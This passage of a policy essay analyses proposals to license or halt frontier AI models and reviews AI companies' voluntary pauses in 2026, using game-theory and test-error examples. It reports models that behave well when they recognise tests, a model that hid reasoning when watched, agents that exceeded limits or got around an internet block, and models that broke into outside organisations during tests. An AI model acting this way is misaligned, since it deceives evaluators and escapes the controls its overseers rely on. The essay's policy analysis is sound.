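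The tester can be the developer, a government laboratory or a private evaluator. Anthropic's framework warns that developers may go "evaluator shopping" for the least demanding tester. It suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones at random. The looser draft bill that the company later gave to members of Congress would let developers pay their auditors directly as long as the pay did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

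The law must also set out who can refuse a licence, on what grounds, and where a company can appeal. The power to withdraw a licence matters too, because some faults appear only in use, but it helps little once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Which proposals are licences

Licensing became a prominent idea in Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for safety standards, registration and reporting. They discussed requiring a licence to release a model, and possibly to train one, as one way to make developers comply. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee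 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the 2023 hearing, proposed a licensing body later that year. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is milder. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model, but they could release the model even if it did badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

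The clearest current licensing proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would require reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need testing in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

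Many of Jayapal's conditions have little to do with the dangers of a particular model. Companies would have to put a union representative on the board and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Evidence about dangerous capabilities doesn't justify these rules, though there may be other good reasons for them. They also make the measure more burdensome.

In June, Amodei proposed an aviation-style scheme with the power to block only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account from a conservative site, his November principles would require a risk assessment before training or internal use, and the government could block the training or the use through a defined administrative process. The evaluators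 inside each company would also provide a standing audit.

The documents Amodei's company, Anthropic, has written for legislators are more cautious. Under one option in its framework, an agency could act only if a required report was missing, the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or lacked time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own judgement of the danger.

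Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would still have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft. In the article, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

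The licences in the FRONTIER Act are for auditors. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organizations". Every very large developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. PolicyRisk puts the cut-off for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend work on the model. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day.

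Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions this approach, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In September, one of the bill's authors hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

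Senate negotiators have discussed something close to Amodei's scheme. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain releases, though these blocks could be challenged in federal court. In September, nobody had published a text, and the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would only require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

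The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report incidents, but they don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

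| Proposal or law | What the authority could stop | Who decides | If the authority does nothing | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Work above a set capability | A new agency | The company waits | Licence |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Release, possibly training | A regulator | The company waits, if governments choose this option | Licence as one option |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Release by a developer that avoids testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | A tested model goes ahead | Compulsory testing |
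| Amodei (June 2026) | Release | Government | The company must still complete the tests | Between a licence and a power to stop |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Training, internal use and release | Government | The company must still complete the assessment and tests | Between a licence and a power to stop |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Release or use | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The company goes ahead | Disclosure and audit, with a court order in extreme cases |
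| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Development and release | Secretary of Commerce | The company goes ahead | Disclosure and audit, with an emergency power to stop |
| Jayapal's charter (October 2026) | The company's operation, and release of high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority | The company waits | Licence |
| EU AI Act (enforced since August 2026) | Sale in the EU | European Commission | The company goes ahead | Disclosure and assessment, with a power to stop |

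Only Altman's old proposal, one option in Anderljung and colleagues' plan, and Jayapal's framework are full licensing schemes. The FRONTIER Act is not, so arguments against licensing do not fully apply to it, and passing it would not be a success for someone who thinks only a licence is enough.

### How test errors affect a licence

A licence is only as reliable as the test used to grant it. In this illustration, developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones.

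| | Test fails the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| 95 safe models | 9 or 10 | 85 or 86 |

The authority blocks 13 or 14 models, but only about 30 per cent of those are dangerous, so most of the refusals are mistakes. One dangerous model gets through, and the share of dangerous models on the market falls from 5 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

The test is worthwhile only if the four disasters it prevents would cost more than the nine or ten needless delays it causes, so the average harm from a dangerous model must be at least 2.4 times the cost of delaying a safe one. If a delay costs $500 million, the harm must average about $1.2 billion. The share of dangerous models matters even more. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the same test blocks about 125 safe models for every dangerous one it catches, and the harm must be about 125 times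 the cost of a delay.

A second test can reduce the mistakes. If the authority refuses only models that fail two independent tests, it wrongly blocks about one safe model instead of nine or ten, and it still catches 3.2 of the 5 dangerous ones on average. But if a developer may try three independent evaluators and needs a pass from only one, a dangerous model gets through 49 per cent of the time instead of 20. The rules for assigning evaluators therefore matter a great deal in a scheme like Anthropic's.

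Dangerous models may also recognise that they are being tested. If they recognise it three times in four and behave well each time, the test catches only one of the five, while safe models fail as often as before. The authority would then impose almost all of the scheme's burden for a quarter of the benefit. This is less of a problem for tests of whether outsiders can break a filter or a sealed test environment, because those tests depend less on the model's willingness to misbehave when watched.

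### No agreed standard

Neel Guha and colleagues argued against early licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). A licensing authority needs criteria for telling acceptable models from unacceptable ones, which experts had not agreed on, and skilled staff to apply them. If it lacks either, it will approve nearly everything or refuse licenses for poor reasons.

Some people who want much stronger restraint agree. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover and Sheffield therefore consider case-by-case approval too weak, whereas Guha and colleagues treat the lack of a standard as a reason for governments to be wary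 of licensing.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would avoid writing a fixed test into law. As Fathom describes it, competing verifiers would improve their own methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. That would help with ordinary faults but work poorly for catastrophes, which should be so rare that a bad verifier could keep a clean record for years.

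In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He wanted companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, and policymakers to encourage this instead of fixing detailed rules or waiting. His approach suits audits well, because an auditor can report that a practice is weak without deciding whether the company may continue, while refusing a license requires firmer grounds.

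But authorities can refuse an application on narrower grounds without a complete theory of AI safety. They can ask whether outsiders got past the filter on pathogen advice, or whether agents escaped from an environment the developer had called sealed. An assessment limited to these questions would miss other dangers, but a refused company would know what it had to fix.

### Capture and the regulators' lack of knowledge

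Hot Air accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It argues that the outside evaluators in his plan would come from an AI safety movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic, so the company's friends would end up supervising its rivals. Much of this argument rests on association, and specialists knowing each other doesn't show that they would falsify results. But few people are qualified to do the evaluations, and a law that makes them gatekeepers gives them power over companies in which some may have interests.

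Trump drew a different conclusion from the same appeals. WLRN quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that strong rules would ruin them, their support is hard to explain as self-interest. But they may support strong rules in essays while backing weaker ones in Congress.

Bullock makes that charge in a post on X that Common Dreams reproduces. He wrote that people must now judge Anthropic by its actions, and that the one federal bill it had supported would do none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and audits. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should do this only in return for a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. In November, in a passage quoted by thezvi,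 Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock suggested that someone settle the matter by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

The common worry that licences protect big companies from small ones is weaker where a revenue threshold exempts the small ones. Under Anthropic's framework or the FRONTIER Act's top tier, only large companies would bear the heaviest duties, whereas under Jayapal's proposal a start-up would need a charter too. Capture can still occur through the standard that companies must meet. If the authority adopts the tests that today's leading companies already run, those companies will pass with little extra work, while a company with a safer but unfamiliar design will have to persuade the examiner that it is safe.

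The protections in Anthropic's framework include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs with developers. None of these prevents a company from writing its reports to satisfy the examiner. thezvi complains that Anthropic produced one safety document to comply with California's law and kept another that it actually follows.

Regulators also know much less than the companies. Amodei concedes that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He says his own company has had the same trouble with its voluntary rules. When it commits to a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the compliance effort can go to unimportant ones, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

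Money is part of the problem. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a June draft would have given the government's AI testing centre $300 million over three years. The centre's whole budget would be $100 million a year, a tenth of the research spending at which Anthropic's framework applies to a developer.

Private evaluators ease the authority's shortage of staff, and evaluators inside the companies would see things that no published report contains. The authority still needs enough experts of its own to recognize a poor evaluation. The same is true of audits. Ignorant or captured auditors give false assurance, but a captured licensing authority can also keep competitors out of the market.

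### Political abuse

In June 2026, the US government ran something close to a licensing scheme under its export laws. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models and said the order was based on a misunderstanding about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

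Two weeks later, the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. Altman said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

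Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says the department never explained the controls. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration, because in March the Defence Secretary had labelled it a supply chain risk. There is no public proof that the June order was retaliation. But without published reasons, an outsider can't tell a justified safety order from a political one.

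Opponents can fairly cite this as an example of how officials use such a power. Supporters can reply that officials already have the power and that a licensing statute could limit it. A good statute would name the grounds for refusal, require written reasons, treat equally capable models alike and provide a quick appeal to a court. Amodei calls for similar protections, as does Anthropic's framework.

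The draft bill protects developers much more. It would stop every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model by itself, and Commerce would have to go to court. If it had been law in June, an order like the one Anthropic received would apparently have needed a judge's approval. A judge is a strong check on political abuse, but the draft's threshold of imminent catastrophe would also rule out many refusals that have nothing to do with politics. Jayapal's framework carries the opposite risk, since a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, whose members might base their votes on the company's politics or donations.

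### Open models and developers abroad

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Academic researchers and small companies use open models because they are cheap and nobody can cut off access. A release licence would affect open models more than closed ones. An authority can license a closed model on the condition that its developer monitors users and repairs faults, but the publisher of an open model can't promise to do either, because users can remove the model's safeguards.

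This difference also makes prior permission more valuable for open models. An authority with a power to stop can act against a closed model after problems appear, but it cannot recall published weights. A reasonable compromise is to exempt models below the frontier, since their abilities are already available elsewhere, and to examine the rare open model that would add a dangerous ability. This keeps the burden on open research low, provided someone updates the threshold as closed models advance.

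A national licence can stop a foreign developer from selling a model in that country, but not from training it abroad. The EU's rules can block sales in this way because they cover every general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer built it. Large foreign companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply. Such rules do little against foreign open weights, which anyone can download.

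*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favours policies that do not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. A licence could fail that test if it delayed careful developers while others went ahead. The harm to the country requiring the licence would depend on the length of the delay and the size of the country's lead. A review of a few weeks would do little harm, but one of several years would probably let another country take the lead. Licensing aircraft, drugs and reactors has usually taken years.

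### What aircraft, drugs and reactors show

Amodei's model is aviation, which has an excellent safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Licensing doesn't explain all of that drop, because engines, navigation, training and accident investigation improved too. The process is also slow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would double 15 times in five years.

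The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a mature licensing system can fail. The FAA certified it in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and investigators traced both to a flight-control system whose dangers Boeing and the FAA had underestimated. China grounded the aircraft after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later and kept the plane out of service for 20 months, which was possible because airlines can park aircraft. The case supports the worry about regulatory capture and shows the value of being able to withdraw a licence.

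The gains and losses from licensing are easier to see with drugs. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up an application to sell thalidomide in the United States because she thought the safety data inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in America. At that time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding the paperwork incomplete. In 1962, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

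That protection has also done harm. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, although other economists dispute how much of the fall it caused. Amodei says drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, with most of that time spent on trials, and he wants to shorten this for drugs that AI helps to discover. When a drug works, patients can die waiting for it. The FDA made decisions faster after a 1992 law gave it money to hire more reviewers, and it kept its power to refuse drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

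Slow and expensive licensing can help stall an industry, as it did with nuclear power in the United States. In February 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, nearly four years after the application. They were the first it had approved for construction since 1978. Licensing was only one cause of that gap, along with weak demand and high building costs. Construction problems then delayed the reactors' commercial operation until 2023 and 2024.

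No member of the American public is known to have died of radiation from a commercial reactor accident. But when a country burns coal because it did not build a reactor, the air pollution kills people. By common estimates, coal causes several hundred times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl. A nuclear regulator that is blamed for accidents but not for coal pollution has a reason to be too strict. An AI regulator would have the same reason, because people would blame it for an attack it failed to prevent but would never learn which medicines it had delayed.

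Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks, and a drug company can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Licensing AI in the same way assumes measurements of similar quality, which AI lacks. A licensing process that takes several years would also be pointless, because AI advances so quickly that the model would be obsolete before it was licensed.

### What the power to refuse adds

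The main alternative combines audits with liability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Their many co-authors include Dean Ball, who opposes much AI regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposes that developers disclose how they build and test their models, and that courts hold them liable for harm under existing law. He would not regulate development itself. Audits would strengthen his proposal because an injured person could use an auditor's warning to show that the developer had been careless.

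Liability works well when a developer can pay for the harm. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion but carries a 2 per cent chance of causing $300 billion of damage through the developer's carelessness. The expected damage is $6 billion, so nobody should release the model. A developer that could pay in full would face that expected loss and hold back. But a developer worth $40 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $0.8 billion and it still expects to profit. An audit would reveal the danger but wouldn't change that calculation unless customers or investors reacted. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence would stop the release.

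Liability may not be strong enough even for the largest companies. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, but that value is based on its share price, and a disaster could wipe it out just when victims needed the money. No payment could make up for mass death anyway. A court would also have to trace the harm to the model, which would be hard if an attacker had used several models.

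The power to refuse a licence is most useful where the harm would be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse, and where a test can detect the danger reasonably well. Courts and ordinary regulators can deal with fraud and copyright disputes, because those harms can be compensated or reversed. Vague fears about a future model's character don't give a test anything specific enough to detect. Help with making a pathogen, and the publication of weights for a model with a proven dangerous ability, come closest to meeting both conditions.

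This still leaves a choice between a licence and a power to stop, which differ when the authority is late. In the earlier example of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, suppose the authority can examine only 60 before their planned release dates. A power to stop would let the other 40 go ahead, including 2 dangerous ones on average, while a licence would make all 40 wait. The licence would therefore delay about 19 safe models for each dangerous one, ignoring testing errors. If the authority has enough staff to examine every model in time, the two systems give almost the same result. Hiring examiners may then reduce harm as much as changing the legal default, with much less delay to safe models.

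AI legislators could copy a compromise from American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can proceed, but they can extend the review by asking for more information. An AI law could use such a deadline for most covered models and require explicit approval for the few where a mistake would be irreversible. The deadline would prevent the authority from holding up developers by failing to act, and the notice would give it a chance to intervene before release.

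On present evidence, the case for compulsory audits by independent evaluators is stronger than the case for a general licence to develop AI. Audits require less agreement about what is safe, and their findings would show whether a standard fit for licensing is possible. There is already a good case for refusing permission when an evaluator has shown that a safeguard against a severe harm does not work and the developer wants to proceed anyway. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require the risk to be "imminent", but that is too late, because a broken safeguard may do no harm until somebody exploits it, which could be months after release.

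## Restraint by companies

A company can slow down without waiting for a licensing law. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to stop some work on new models, and the heads of four leading developers said publicly that the industry should go slower. How far such restraint can go depends on what each company expects its rivals to do.

### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or continue. The payoffs in this table are invented, and company A's comes first.

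| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both continue and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. Promises don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise to pause gains by breaking its own.

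The game changes if the risk of a disaster lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Each company then does best to pause if its rival pauses (3 against 2) and to continue if its rival continues (1 against 0). Neither wants to cheat any more, but each needs assurance that the other will pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pause only if *p* is above one half. With four rivals, any of which could ruin the pause by continuing, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely to pause, assuming they decide independently.

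In the second game, a reliable way to check on rivals could be enough for the companies to agree to a pause. In the first, they would also need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The game they are in depends on how dangerous they think racing is, so direct evidence of danger makes voluntary restraint easier.

Repeated play can make restraint worthwhile even in the first game. If each company keeps pausing only as long as the other does, a company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It does worse by cheating if the chance of another round is above one third. But this works only while rivals can see the cheating and nobody can win the whole contest in one round. AI that does AI research could break the second condition. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a company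 that pauses for a month now loses about a month of its lead. If a rival's AI were doing all its research at three times the present speed, the company would lose three months, and the gap might keep growing.

A company may also continue because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives illustrative numbers. If fast development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and 60 per cent in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it, and at most one can be right about being the safest. It also gives no reason to oppose a pause that everyone joins.

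*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

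Suppose that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know both capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

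These percentages follow from the assumptions and don't estimate any real risk. The direction of each effect is more useful, although extra teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The finding about information concerns capabilities, so it doesn't count against letting rivals check each other's safeguards. It does give companies a reason to be careful about publishing how fast their models are improving, and OpenAI has begun to publish this.

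### Promises that depend on rivals

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. They objected to a race to build systems that nobody could understand or control, so the letter was mainly a response to pace. No laboratory paused, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

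Later in 2023, Anthropic made a pledge that did not depend on what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

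The company has replaced the pledge with safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also has commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had moved in a similar direction ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Rodriguez paraphrases it as permission to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out four conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully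 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Read strictly, the clause permits very little, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

Anthropic offers to match its rivals' caution, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to respond to their carelessness. An offer to match suits an assurance game, in which each company prefers to pause if the others do. But two companies that each promise to pause once the other has stopped can both keep their promises without ever pausing. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of those developers will never stop.

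### What companies stopped in 2026

Despite these incentives, OpenAI held back three times in 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model.

| Step | Stated reason | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The breach of Hugging Face and Astra's skill at hacking | Later-stage training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Security work and safety tests | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
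| OpenAI, September | Safety and security work, after agents had exceeded their limits | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research runs and product releases | At least six weeks, to January |

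By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. The company announced the details on 18 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to Rodriguez, the researchers testing Astra had found that it could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI had used the pause to tighten its security but released the model without resolving that doubt.

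Press reports disagree about what prompted the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around a block on internet access on 20 September. In a later statement, OpenAI said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed on 28 September.

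Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had, and that no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it needs more time.

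Anthropic's share prospectus is good evidence for a delay of some kind, though not for its exact length or for Anthropic's motive. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blogger believes that the company did move something. But the blogger also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages, as it might have done anyway.

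The delay probably has little effect on safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the run can use better methods when it starts. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, and his estimate depends on a model of future progress that nobody can test yet.

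Lifland expects more from a measure that attracted less notice, Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors. He estimates that if the company kept to this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait would apply to every new generation of models, whereas a delay to one training run happens only once. The weak point is that research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as such research.

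It is unclear whether any of this led rivals to stop. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, but it had a separate reason, because its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, after OpenAI's September pause. A few hours after Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become, rather than a matching delay.

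The three OpenAI steps all followed incidents or worrying test results. By the company's account, Anthropic's delay is the only step that did not, and it comes closest to a response to the speed of progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that some weeks earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR had read internal data and interviewed staff. This estimate is less reassuring than Anthropic's own report in September of no sustained doubling. But Amodei's stated reason for the delay was that safeguards were not good enough for the next model, and he did not rely on the speed of progress alone.

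The game may explain why incidents stop work more readily than fast progress does. When a company can't control its own agents, continuing may be bad for it whatever its rivals do. If an unsafe model lowered its payoff from continuing to −1, the company would pause without any agreement or assurance, even if a rival kept going, because the payoff from pausing is 0. But it would also resume as soon as its own problem looked fixed, even if the danger the companies create together had not changed.

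### Letters and accords

Collective restraint would address that shared danger directly, but so far the companies have agreed only on the aim, not the terms. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have now signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to build those means, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

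Their main reason is the pace of AI progress, especially the possibility that automated AI research will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. In the personal comments beneath the letter, Matthew Rahtz of Google writes that recent progress has been "a shock" even after three years of testing AI capabilities. His colleague Stephanie Chan has been surprised repeatedly, even though she kept updating her predictions. This testimony from specialists deserves some weight, but it includes no dated forecasts and is relevant only to premise 1. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues that efforts to reduce the risks may fail to keep up with new models that arrive every couple of weeks. This is the better argument, and it does not depend on surprise.

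Several signatories describe the two-company game. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Starting early would help because a company is more likely to agree to a pause if it already knows how it would check on the others.

The company heads' agreement of 12 September was looser than the letter. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, though Hassabis said the details still needed working through. The company heads did not agree on how slow development should be, when slowing would start or what would happen to a company that did not slow down. The firmest result was the promise by Anthropic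 and OpenAI to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the agreement.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei sees its provisions as similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators. They do not require any company to train or release models more slowly, so the accord is a form of oversight rather than restraint.

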